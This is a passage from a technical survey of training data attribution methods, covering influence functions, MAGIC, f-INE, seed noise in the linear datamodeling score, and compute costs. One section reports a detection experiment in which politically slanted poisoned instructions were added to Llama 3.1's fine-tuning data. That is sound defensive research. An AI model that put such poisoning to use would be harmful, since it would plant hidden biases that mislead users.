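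One theorem concerns what happens to unrolled differentiation as training goes on. Let rₜ be the estimated change in the weights at step t from removing example i. It follows the recursion from the section on MAGIC, with the sign reversed because the example is being removed:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/b) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

where the last term appears only when the batch contains i. The proof then has four steps:

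1. If the step size gradually shrinks, the noise from random batches averages out, and training follows the smooth path of steepest descent.
2. When that path settles at a local minimum, the Hessian and the gradient of example i stop changing.
3. In directions where the loss curves upwards, old contributions to r fade while new ones keep arriving. They balance when H·r = (1/n)∇ℓᵢ, which is the influence function.
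4. In flat directions nothing fades, so r keeps whatever it picked up earlier in training.

So r tends to the influence function plus a part in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The Hessian has no inverse when there are flat directions, so the theorem uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian along the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. An implementation needs a cutoff for flatness, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues drop any direction whose curvature is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest.

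The three-point line fit shows the convergence. The table gives the change in θ from removing C, with a step size of 0.25 and every point in each batch. This leaves no batch noise, so the step size doesn't need to shrink.

| Steps | Unrolled differentiation | Influence function at the same weights | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −0.92 | −0.67 | −1.19 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −1.34 |
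| 10 | −0.35 | −0.33 | −1.16 |
| 20 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.03 |

After 20 steps the two estimates are the same, but both are a third of the actual change. The theorem shows only that the estimates converge to each other. They can still differ from the result of retraining, because both extrapolate from a tiny change in the example's data weight.

In the two-weight model from the first section, both estimates are 0 once training has converged, because slightly lowering the example's data weight still leads to the same perfect fit. The procedure therefore predicts no change in the distribution, but removing the example triples the gap between the two models.

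### Which conditions does real training meet?

The theorem needs several conditions, and ordinary training can break most of them.

| Condition | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly | Networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero |
| The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares do not | A constant step size, or any run that stops |
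| The weights and r stay bounded | Rough training, where small changes keep growing |
| At a minimum, example i has no slope along the flat directions | An example that the model could still fit better by moving along a flat direction |
| All curvatures other than zero stay above some fixed value | Large networks with many nearly flat directions |
| Training settles quickly once it is near a minimum | The same nearly flat directions |
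| Training ends at a local minimum, not a saddle point | Training stopped early |

The proof also assumes plain SGD with every batch drawn independently, whereas most training programs shuffle the data once per pass and many use Adam.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the weights can move as far as necessary, and a finite sum of squares, so that the batch noise eventually dies out. Steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. With a constant step size, the noise never dies out, so the weights keep moving around the minimum and r keeps changing. A smaller step reduces this movement. Stopping early causes a different problem because r still depends on gradients from earlier weights, as the first rows of the line-fit table show.

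The nearly flat directions are probably the hardest part for large networks. With step size η, the weights take roughly 1/(ηh) steps to settle along a direction with curvature h. The standard concrete experiment used a constant step size of 0.03 after a short warm-up, with momentum that made the steps about ten times as effective, and stopped after 580 steps. By that calculation, the weights had not yet settled along any direction with curvature below about 0.006. SOURCE and damped influence functions account for this by limiting how far the weights can move in such directions, while the undamped formula assumes that training ran forever.

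Even so, the conclusion held fairly well in a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Across 103 test points, the correlation between the changes predicted by the two methods rose to about 90% late in training, and it was higher with smaller steps. Leaving out the flat directions hardly altered the predictions. This suggests the conditions are stricter than necessary for a small regression network. It is weak evidence about a language model that goes through its data once, where the derivative may not stay bounded, and the derivative overflowed in Lee and colleagues' run of 30,518 steps.

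### The best small shift between two distributions

The other theorem starts from an idealised distribution of finished models rather than from the training path. This is a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of weights is proportional to exp(−β × loss). β acts as an inverse temperature, and when it is large, almost all the probability lies where the loss is lowest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose this distribution because a version of SGD with added noise tends towards it.

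Reducing example i's data weight by a small amount changes the loss and therefore the distribution. The theorem asks which small shift of every model would best turn the old distribution into the new one. At low temperature, this amounts to choosing the shift r that makes the altered loss as low as possible, which means minimising

½ · rᵀHr − rᵀ∇ℓᵢ

The solution is the influence function before dividing by n. For C in the line fit, H is 2 and the gradient is −2, so the expression is r² + 2r. It is lowest at r = −1, and dividing by 3, the number of training points, gives −0.33, as before.

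This derivation doesn't need a unique minimum, but it has two other demanding conditions. First, the loss must have a minimum. Cross-entropy on perfectly classified data has none unless training also penalises large weights, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. Second, example i must have the same loss at every global minimum. A network that can fit all its data perfectly meets this condition, but then every example's gradient is zero at those minima, so the best small shift is zero.

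A more serious limitation is that the theorem measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, divided by β. Suppose that half of all training runs end in a valley where the model predicts 0 and half in a valley where it predicts 1, and that removing one training example would change the split to 80 to 20. The average prediction would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.22, but once divided by β it approaches zero as β grows, so the theorem treats them as equally good. Differences in how widely the models spread within a valley disappear in the same way.

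Shifting trained models can't reproduce such a change either, since each shifted model stays close to where it was. If the data affect which valley a run ends in, only retraining will show it. The pilot experiments suggest this is a real concern for networks trained from scratch, where changing a single initial weight can lead to a different valley. If such changes are equally likely in every direction, which neither theorem shows, the split stays the same and the local shift is still the right prediction for the distribution.

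Bae and colleagues' proximal objective explains what the same formula does to one finished model. The distributional reading is the stronger claim that a set of shifted models resembles a set of retrained ones. The theorems make it reasonable to substitute influence functions for unrolled differentiation after long, smooth training. The evidence that the shifted distribution is right comes from the experiments, and those that test more than the mean are still few and small.

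### Influence as a statistical test

Panda and colleagues compare the two distributions with a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees a trained model's loss and has to guess whether the training data included a certain example. They can raise a false alarm, by saying the example was missing when it was there, or make a miss, by saying it was there when it was missing. A stricter test has fewer false alarms but more misses. Panda and colleagues define the example's f-influence as the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

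A whole curve is awkward to use as a score, and the curves for two examples can cross, in which case neither example is more influential in every respect. Panda and colleagues therefore reduce the curve to one number, μ. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is now the miss rate, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For two bell curves of equal width, μ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and every point on the trade-off curve gives the same value. In the earlier pilot example, the effect was 0.005 and the standard deviation over seeds was 0.05, so μ is 0.1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then miss the removal 94% of the time. The miss rate falls to 74% when μ is 1 and to 9% when μ is 3.

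The argument for using a single number is that training consists of many small steps. Just as the sum of many random quantities tends towards a bell curve, the combined trade-off curve of many steps tends towards the curve for telling two bell curves apart. But this combined curve applies to an observer who sees the result of every step. Seeing only the finished model gives less information, so the combined μ is an upper limit. A hundred steps with a μ of 0.1 each give at most 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the true value could be close to 0 if later training erases the effect, as it seems to have done for the loss on Speck and Shepard's passages. Panda and colleagues define μ as a bound in their conference poster, as is conventional in privacy research, so an example with no effect satisfies the definition for every positive μ.

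The argument also doesn't show that the losses of finished models follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations. Suppose removing an example leaves the mean loss unchanged but doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2. If the test classifies the example as missing whenever the loss is more than t above the mean, the formula gives μ = t/2. This is 1 for t = 2, 1.5 for t = 3 and −1 for t = −2, so both the size and the sign of μ depend on the threshold.

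### How f-INE estimates it

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the example and hundreds without it. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, uses gradients from a single run:

1. At each of many checkpoints, take a random batch, add the example to it, and compute how well the batch's gradients line up with the gradient of the query. Collect these numbers in a "with" set.
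2. Do the same with another random batch that leaves the example out, and collect the results in a "without" set.
3. Compute the same signal for an auxiliary model and subtract it from both sets, to remove trends that all training shares.
4. Try every possible threshold for telling the two sets apart, compute μ for each, and keep the value furthest from zero.

The auxiliary model needs training too, so the algorithm as printed takes two runs. That is still very little compared with hundreds.

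However, f-INE computes something quite far from its definition. For both sets of numbers, the main model trained on the example, so neither set comes from a model that never saw it. The numbers also vary over the checkpoints and batches of one run, whereas the definition concerns variation over seeds.

One example also has little effect on a batch average. In a batch of 64, its gradient match must be about eight standard deviations from the average to move the result as much as ordinary variation between batches does. The printed algorithm computes the auxiliary signal only on the batch that contains the example. If the main and auxiliary models responded identically to every example, the "with" set would be all zeros, while the "without" set would still vary because it subtracts one random batch from another. The test could then distinguish the sets even if the example had no effect. Since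 this affects every example, the ranking may still be useful, but μ would not have its stated meaning.

### How stable and useful are the scores?

Panda and colleagues tested whether f-INE could find poisoned data. They added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden and 50 on abortion to a fine-tuning dataset, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, using three seeds. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. LESS averages gradient matches over checkpoints instead of comparing two sets.

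The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. f-INE's scores also varied less between seeds. Panda and colleagues divided each score's standard deviation over the three seeds by the absolute value of its mean, and this ratio was on average 64% lower for f-INE.

That ratio favours f-INE for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A score with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a standard deviation-to-mean ratio of 2. Adding 1 to the score in every run lowers the ratio to 0.095 without making the score more informative. LESS averages positive and negative gradient matches, so its scores are often near zero. f-INE keeps the μ furthest from zero, which pushes its scores away from zero.

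A test on MNIST avoids this problem by comparing which examples each method selected in different runs. The overlap between two runs is the number of examples both selected divided by the number either selected. It averaged 0.94 for f-INE, 0.74 for TRAK, 0.57 for influence functions and 0.56 for TracIn, so f-INE's selections were more stable. But when the task was to find mislabelled digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn, which suggests that much of TracIn's instability didn't affect how many mislabelled digits it found.

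Stable scores are also not always desirable. Swapping the order of two training images cut one image's influence-function score from 8.65 to 3.42, while its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44. Panda and colleagues present the larger drop as a fault, which it is for someone who wants the mean effect. But the order could have mattered in the run that produced a particular model, and someone studying that model could learn by how much only by retraining.

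LESS gave one poisoned instruction a score of 0.04 and f-INE gave it 2.64, because the two sets had similar averages but one had a long tail. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference. But the long tail was in the "without" set, whose batches leave the instruction out, so it isn't clear that the instruction caused it. None of these experiments compared the scores with the results of retraining.

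### What each summary hides

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose another summary, the rise in a prediction's entropy, or uncertainty, when the data are removed. They compute it with a simplified probabilistic model built from the network's gradients, so it measures that model's uncertainty rather than the spread over training seeds. Entropy can also summarize the spread over seeds. Shifting a distribution without changing its shape leaves its entropy the same, and doubling its width raises the entropy by 0.69 nats.

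To compare the summaries, suppose a query's loss has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 over seeds, following a bell curve. There are three candidates for removal:

- Without A, every run's loss is 0.1 higher.
- Without B, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation doubles.
- Without C, 98% of runs are unaffected, but 2% fail and have a loss about 5 higher.

The last column gives the chance that the best possible test would detect the removal from a single run, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

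| Removed | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance | Change in entropy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 13% |
| B | 0 | +0.12 | 0.20 | +0.69 | 33% |
| C | +0.10 | +0.49 | 0.64 | +0.10 | 7% |

The mean doesn't distinguish a small, consistent harm from a rare, severe one, and it misses B altogether. Variance and entropy both miss A. The Wasserstein distance detects all three removals but doesn't show the kind of change. The test ranks C last because 98% of runs look normal, although C may be the removal a developer most needs to know about. When removing data swaps the losses of individual models, as in the earlier example, the first four measures are all 0 and the test's chance of detection is 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

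Rare failures, like those that occur when models are trained without C, are also hard to find by training more models. Fifty runs without C have a 36% chance of containing no failure, and shifting fifty successful models by small amounts won't produce one.

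## Checking an estimate against retraining

Retraining tests an attribution method fairly only if it measures the effect that the method estimates. Suppose an engineer removes three sets of examples, X, Y and Z, one at a time, and retrains with two seeds each time.

| Set removed | Effect with seed 1 | Effect with seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Y | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
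| Z | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

A method that predicts the effects for seed 1 perfectly has an LDS of 1 against the models retrained with seed 1, but an LDS of −0.5 against the averages.

Testing a run-specific effect means retraining with the original seed and the same batches, but giving the removed examples a data weight of zero. Testing a mean effect means retraining on each subset with several seeds and averaging the results. Testing a distributional effect requires two samples of models, one trained with the data and one without.

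The tests also differ in which seeds the attribution may use. A run-specific score has to come from the same seed as the retraining. For a mean effect, the models that produce the scores should have different seeds from the models that test them, because shared randomness could otherwise make the two agree. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the two groups apart in *dattri*, a paper on a library for attribution and benchmarking. For each LDS benchmark, they train 100 models on random halves of the data, using 50 to compute scores and the other 50 to test them.

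### Distributional versions of the LDS

The ordinary LDS already tests mean effects if each average uses enough seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalise it by replacing the change in the average with any other comparison of two distributions. For each random subset, they measure how much the retrained models' outputs differ from those of models trained on all the data, for example by the Wasserstein distance or the change in variance. They compute the same quantity from the predicted outputs, then take the rank correlation between the measured and predicted values across subsets.

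These versions can distinguish between methods that the ordinary LDS cannot. In the experiments, using the full Hessian instead of ignoring curvature between layers improved only the Wasserstein score. Correcting the scale of EK-FAC's estimates slightly raised its Wasserstein and variance scores. It left the mean score unchanged, because multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change their order.

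Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein score for future benchmarks. It is a sensible addition, but their protocol takes 1,050 training runs: 50 seeds for each of 20 subsets, plus 50 models trained on all the data. The score is also sensitive to noise. With only 20 subsets, the score for one query has a standard error of about 0.23 when the true value is near zero. Averaging over queries reduces this error less than it would if the scores were independent, because all the queries share the same trained models.

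The Wasserstein score is also more sensitive than the mean effect to errors in the baseline. Suppose the models trained on all the data have, by chance, an average loss 0.02 too high. One removal actually lowers the mean loss by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.06, with no change in spread. The measured changes are −0.07 and +0.04. Ranking by mean effect still puts the removals in the right order, but the Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it scores them 0.07 and 0.04 and ranks the smaller change above the larger one.

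A rank correlation also doesn't measure how close the predicted distribution is to the retrained one. To check this directly, one can measure the distance between the predicted and retrained outputs and compare it with two others. The first is the distance between the original and retrained outputs, which is the error from predicting no change. The second is the distance between the outputs of two separate groups of retrained models, each as large as the predicted sample, which is about the best any prediction could achieve.

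### How seed noise lowers the score

Researchers who test mean effects rarely train enough models to know the true averages. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse work out how much the resulting error lowers the LDS.

Let F be the true average measurement for a subset, and let g be the method's prediction. An average over R seeds is F plus some leftover noise. Let σ² be the variance of the measurement over seeds. If every subset has its own seeds, then:

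1. The noise is unrelated to the prediction, so the covariance between g and the observed average is the same as the covariance between g and F.
2. The noise adds σ²/R to the variance of the observed averages.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the two variances, so the larger variance makes it smaller.

Let λ be the noise-to-signal ratio, which is σ² divided by the variance of F across subsets. Then

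observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. Using more subsets makes the estimate of the lowered value more precise but doesn't remove the effect.

The paper reports the median estimate of λ over queries for three experiments, each with random halves of the training data. The other columns give the score of a method that predicts every mean effect perfectly.

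| Experiment | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, ρ. If the predictions and results are jointly normal, the rank (Spearman) correlation is (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2), and the first row in rank correlations would be 0.46, 0.75 and 0.92. The two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02 in the paper's tests.

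Only the ResNet-9 models start from new random weights, which probably explains much of the difference in λ. Raw scores from CIFAR-10 are therefore not comparable with those from the other two. TRAK's LDS of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 used five seeds per subset, so without seed noise it would be about 0.27/0.77 = 0.35. The EK-FAC ensemble's 0.46 on GPT-2 would rise only to 0.48. Seed noise explains some of TRAK's low score, but most of the gap between that score and 1 must have another cause.

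### Smaller removals need more seeds

The ratio λ depends on how much data the test removes. If the effects of separate examples add up, the variance of F across random subsets is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction removed. This product is 0.25 when half the data is removed and about 0.01 when 1% is removed, so the signal variance is about 25 times smaller at 1%. If the seed noise stays the same, λ on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.43 to about 87. A perfect predictor of the mean would then score 0.11 with one seed per subset, and would need around 370 seeds per subset to score 0.9. These figures are rough, but they explain why tests of mean effects usually remove half the data, even though few people want to know the effect of removing that much.

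Leave-one-out tests are the extreme case because they remove only one training example at a time. Deng, Li and colleagues ran them on two digit classifiers, training 5,000 models for each classifier, one per omitted example. Every method they tested did better than chance for logistic regression, which has little or no seed noise, but none worked for a small neural network.

With 5,000 examples, the signal variance for single removals is about 1,250 times smaller than for random halves. Even if λ for halves were as low as QNLI's 0.19, λ for single removals would be about 240, and a perfect predictor would score only 0.06 if each retraining had its own seed. Every method's failure is therefore weak evidence against any of them. But most of the methods also did much worse on the network when tested on random halves, where noise matters less, so the methods are probably partly at fault.

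### When subsets share a seed

The formula assumes fresh seeds for each subset, as in the CIFAR-10 and QNLI experiments. The WikiText-2 experiment instead used the same 20 seeds for all 400 subsets. To see what this changes, split the measurement for subset S and seed s into three parts:

f(S, s) = F(S) + a(s) + b(S, s)

Here a is the part of the seed's effect that is the same for every subset, and b is the part that varies with the subset. If one seed raises every model's loss by 0.1, then a is 0.1 for that seed. Adding 0.1 to every result doesn't change a correlation, so a cancels and only b lowers the score.

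For this reason, the paper subtracts each seed's average over all subsets before it estimates the noise on WikiText-2. Without that step, λ would include noise that never affected the score, and the correction would raise the score too much. The subtraction also means that WikiText-2's 0.39 excludes a kind of noise that the other two figures include. With fresh seeds for each subset, λ for GPT-2 would be at least as high and possibly much higher.

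With a single shared seed, adding more subsets doesn't average out b. The test then measures agreement with that seed's runs, which is what someone interested in run-specific effects wants. Applying the seed-noise correction in that case would be a mistake, since b is part of the target.

### Correcting for seed noise

The paper's first correction estimates the noise and subtracts it. It requires at least two seeds per subset:

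1. For each subset, compute the variance of the measurement between seeds. Average these variances over all the subsets to estimate σ².
2. Compute the variance of the subset averages, and subtract σ²/R to estimate the variance of F.
3. Compute the correlation again, using this smaller variance.

Suppose R is 2, the variance between seeds is 1.2, and the subset averages have a variance of 0.9. The noise contributes 1.2/2 = 0.6 of that, leaving 0.3 for F, so λ is 4. Correcting for the noise raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(0.9/0.3) = 0.52.

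Two seeds give a poor estimate of the noise for any one subset, but averaging these estimates over hundreds of subsets gives an accurate one. The engineer can then spend the remaining runs on more subsets instead of more seeds. According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging, even with the best choice of R. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction came closer to the noise-free score than 20 seeds without it.

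Most published scores include seed noise, so the paper also shows how to calculate the score a standard five-seed test would have given. Dividing the corrected score by √(1 + λ/5) turns the example's 0.52 into 0.39. With two seeds per subset, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed testing with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings, depending on the dataset and attribution method, and 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer on WikiText-2.

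The correction becomes unreliable when noise dominates. With few subsets, the estimated variance of F can be negative. In its experiments, the paper therefore keeps the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a score. This leaves some noise uncorrected whenever λ/R is above 3. With the λ of 87 estimated above for removals of 1%, the limit would apply to any test with fewer than 29 seeds per subset.

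Correcting for seed noise also matters less for choosing between methods than for judging how good they are. For a given query, λ depends only on the retrained models, so it is the same for every method. The correction therefore doesn't change how two methods tested on the same models rank on any single query, though it can change how their averages over queries rank if some queries are much noisier than others.

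### Forecasting a larger ensemble

The scores themselves are noisy too, and averaging them over an ensemble raises the LDS by an amount that depends on c, the noise-to-signal ratio of one member's predictions. The paper estimates c from the disagreement between members. When two members predict the effects of the same subsets, subtracting one set of predictions from the other cancels what they have in common, and half the variance of the difference is one member's noise. The forecast for E members from K observed ones is

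LDS with E members ≈ (LDS with K members) × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

If two members together score 0.30 and c is 4, the forecast for 20 members is 0.30 × √(3/1.2) = 0.47. In the paper's tests, forecasts from two members (five for single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10) were within 0.008 of the measured score on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2.

Before training more ensemble members, an engineer can use the forecast to check whether they would help. The forecast is easy to misreport, though, because it describes an ensemble that hasn't been trained yet, whereas correcting for seed noise gives a better estimate of how good the existing scores are. In this example, the quality of the two-member scores is still 0.30.

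### Correcting for a small number of subsets

The usual formula for rank correlation is biased when it uses few subsets. On average it misses the true value ρ by

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

where M is the number of subsets and τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of subsets in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the bias usually pulls the score towards zero. If ρ is 0.5 and the data follow a bell curve, τ is about 0.35. The average score is then 0.41 with four subsets and 0.495 with 100.

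An unbiased estimate, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, is

corrected score = ((M + 1) · observed ρ − 3 · observed τ) / (M − 2)

The four-subset example in the first section had an LDS of 0.8. Five of its six pairs were in the right order, so τ is 4/6 = 0.67, and the corrected score is (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.67)/2 = 1. A perfect method would get the same score, but this one put one pair in the wrong order. The correction is right on average but can be badly off for a single query, so it is useful only when averaged over many queries.

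With 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries, most of the random error averaged out, and the bias was the main remaining problem. Estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it, and four subsets gave a score within about 3.2% of the score from all 300. That experiment averaged 40 seeds per subset, so four subsets required 160 training runs. The paper reports similar gains with five seeds.

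### Comparing MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC

Ilyas and Engstrom tested all three methods on one fixed seed. MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9 and the better of the other two scored 0.25, so MAGIC is clearly the best of the three for explaining how data affected that particular model. It may or may not also be the best at predicting mean effects, depending on how high a perfect predictor of the mean could score on the same test.

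Suppose the exact effects of the examples in two runs with different seeds have a correlation of r. If the part that differs between runs is random, the mean effects correlate at √r with the effects in any one run. A method that predicts the mean effects perfectly would then have an LDS of √r for small random removals. The value of r varies a lot between experiments.

In the 100-step windows that Lee and colleagues studied, r between seeds was at most about 0.08, so the score is at most about 0.28. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.39. If that ratio is the same for small removals as for random halves, r is about 0.72 and the score is about 0.85.

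Nobody has reported r for Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9. If it is as low as in Lee and colleagues' windows, 0.25 is close to the best that a predictor of the mean could do, but if it is as high as in the GPT-2 experiment, most of the shortfall is the method's own error. TRAK's corrected score of 0.35 on CIFAR-10 favours the second explanation, because it comes from a test of the mean and is still far below 1.

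The case against EK-FAC is stronger for fine-tuned GPT-2. It scored 0.257 in the test by Quirke and colleagues, well below 0.85, so differences between seeds probably explain only a small part of the gap to MAGIC's 0.983. In the same test, TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to save space, scored 0.184. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full unrolled differentiation that time and compute allow. That is good advice for a run-specific effect. For a mean effect, it might be better to use the same resources to train more seeds, and Quirke and colleagues also mention averaging the results of several training runs.

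A fair comparison would score every method on both run-specific effects and the mean effect across seeds. An engineer could retrain on each of 100 subsets with the same ten seeds, keeping the batches fixed, which takes 1,000 runs. The engineer could then test run-specific effects by comparing each seed's predictions with that seed's results, and test the mean by comparing averaged predictions with averaged results. For a strict test of the mean, the averaged predictions should come from other seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments tested only run-specific effects.

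### Warning signs in a validation

A high score when little data is removed is weak evidence of a high score when much more is removed. MAGIC's scores fall as the share of removed data rises towards 20%, and Lee and colleagues tested nearly all their short windows on the 86-million-weight model by removing 1% of the blocks. The kind of removal matters too, since a random removal rarely takes out every example of one type. The LDS also tests only predictions made by summing separate scores, so *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* also tests direct predictions for whole subsets, which can capture joint effects that a sum misses. Anyone who plans to act on an attribution should retrain at least once without the data they intend to remove, and compare both the size and the direction of the change with the prediction.

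Clipped scores are doubtful until someone has tested them against retraining. In Lee and colleagues' full-length runs, the clipped scores were finite but indistinguishable from chance, with p-values of 0.50 and 0.60. Other steps that limit extreme values, such as heavier damping, need the same test. Comparing the scores with another estimate does not replace retraining. Chen and colleagues measure how closely their less compute-intensive methods reproduce MAGIC's metagradients, which is a good test of the approximation. But in a run where MAGIC itself fails, a method that reproduced its scores exactly would fail too.

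Scores checked on one seed may be useless on another, as Lee and colleagues' scores for single blocks were. An engineer can look for this problem without retraining on subsets, by training once more with a new seed, recomputing the scores and correlating the two sets. A high correlation suggests that the scores will carry over, if they are accurate for at least one of the seeds. A low correlation means that either the effects differ between runs or the estimates are noisy, and either way the scores are a poor guide to the next model.

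Error bars can also mislead when they treat related results as independent. Quirke and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the 400 retrained models, which all 50 queries share. This gave 95% intervals of ±0.005 for MAGIC, ±0.015 for EK-FAC and ±0.039 for SOURCE. In one experiment, the tensor-network paper averaged ten sequences of results for each of two seeds, and it counts these as two replications rather than twenty.

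## Comparing costs and reporting what was found

Estimating how the training data affected one answer from one model can take about four training runs, while estimating the average effect on a hundred answers can take thousands. The table compares the main methods. A "run" is the computation needed to train the model once, and "scoring" means computing a gradient for every training example.

| Method | Effect it estimates | What the user needs | Cost | What the cost grows with |
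|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without chosen data | Run-specific with the original seed; mean or distributional with many seeds | Training program and data | 1 run per removal and seed | Removals and seeds |
| MAGIC | Run-specific | A smooth run that can be replayed exactly | 3–5 runs per query | Queries and seeds |
| SPELL | Run-specific | The same | 3–5 runs per backward pass, plus a forward pass | Passes and seeds |
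| SOURCE | Average over batch orders from one start | A few checkpoints and the data | Scoring and curvature at each checkpoint | Checkpoints and seeds |
| EK-FAC influence function | A local change to the finished model | Final weights and data | Scoring and curvature, once | Seeds |
| TRAK | Mean, over random halves of the data | Training program and data | 1 run and 1 round of scoring per model | Models |
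| Datamodels | Mean, over random subsets | Training program and data | Thousands of runs | Models |
| Shifting an ensemble | Distributional | Several trained models and the data | 1 run per model, plus an attribution for each | Seeds, and queries if MAGIC supplies the shifts |

Scoring can cost more than training. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, worked out the cost of TRAK for language models. If a model trains once on each passage that it later scores, their formula reduces to

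cost of scoring ≈ 1 + k/(3T) training runs

where T is the number of tokens in a passage and k is the length of the projected gradients. The 1 is for the gradients, which take as much computation as training on the same passages, and the rest is for the projection. With their values, T = 2,048 and k = 15,360, scoring costs 3.5 runs. It costs far more when the pool of candidate data is larger than the training set. Their 125-million-weight model trained on 1.33 million passages but scored 80 million, which took about 210 times as much computation as training it.

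### A worked budget

Suppose MAGIC uses as much compute as 4 training runs per query, and TRAK uses 20 models that each take 1 run to train and the equivalent of 3.5 runs to score. To validate the scores, the engineer retrains on 100 random subsets. This takes 100 runs for a run-specific effect, which needs only the original seed. A mean effect needs several seeds per subset, so using five would take 500 runs.

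| Plan | Attribution | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 1 query, 1 model | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| MAGIC, 100 queries, 1 model | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| MAGIC, 100 queries, averaged over 10 seeds | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| TRAK, 100 queries, 20 models | 90 | 500 | 590 |

For a single query, checking MAGIC takes 25 times as much compute as using it. An engineer who already suspects a particular document can skip both by retraining once with the same seed and without the document, which gives the run-specific effect exactly. MAGIC is worth the compute when nobody knows which documents to suspect.

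Validation takes the same amount of compute however many queries there are. For the mean effect, the two-seed correction from the previous section could reduce the 500 runs to about 200.

The TRAK ensemble needs the same 90 runs for 1 query or 1,000, plus a tiny amount of scoring per query, so it uses less compute than MAGIC on one model from 23 queries onward. Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar range in practice. For one CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. These break-even points compare only compute, and the method that uses less may still estimate the wrong effect.

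Sketching raises the break-even point because it uses each backward pass for a mixture of queries. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SPELL had a higher LDS than the other practical ways of using the same number of passes, provided there was at least one pass for every five queries. If the forward pass adds 2 runs, each pass takes 6 runs, which at that ratio is 1.2 runs per query. The TRAK ensemble then starts to take less compute at 75 queries instead of 23. But at the same ratio, with 100 passes for 500 queries, SPELL's LDS was only about half of MAGIC's. SPELL also chooses its first ten mixtures by MAGE's rule, so with 15 passes for 75 queries, only the last five mixtures could differ from MAGE's.

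MAGIC and SPELL need the queries before they start a backward pass, which is inconvenient for a company that receives complaints about its model months after training. Gunn's method can do its heaviest computation before the queries are available. For an error of 0.1, it needs at least 100 training runs and enough storage for 100 models, but each new query then takes only roughly as much compute as running a trained model 100 times. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it uses less total compute than MAGIC after about 25 queries. For large numbers of queries, Quirke and colleagues recommend influence functions with the training gradients saved on disk, so that each new query can reuse them.

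### Learning from small models

A developer can also save computation by studying a small model, called a proxy, and assuming that the data affect a large model in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption on language models with 40 million to 760 million weights. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the smallest, with 19 times fewer weights than the largest, used 370 times less computation.

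Khaddaj and colleagues trained one model of each size on each of ten data sets. Six came from particular sources, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific articles. The other four came from algorithms that select training text, including one run in reverse to pick the most harmful text. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the data sets that gave the large model a low loss also gave the proxy a low loss.

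The two sets of losses were generally highly correlated when the proxies had 57 million weights and used 175 times less computation than the large model. With 40-million-weight proxies, the correlation remained high on four test sets but was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

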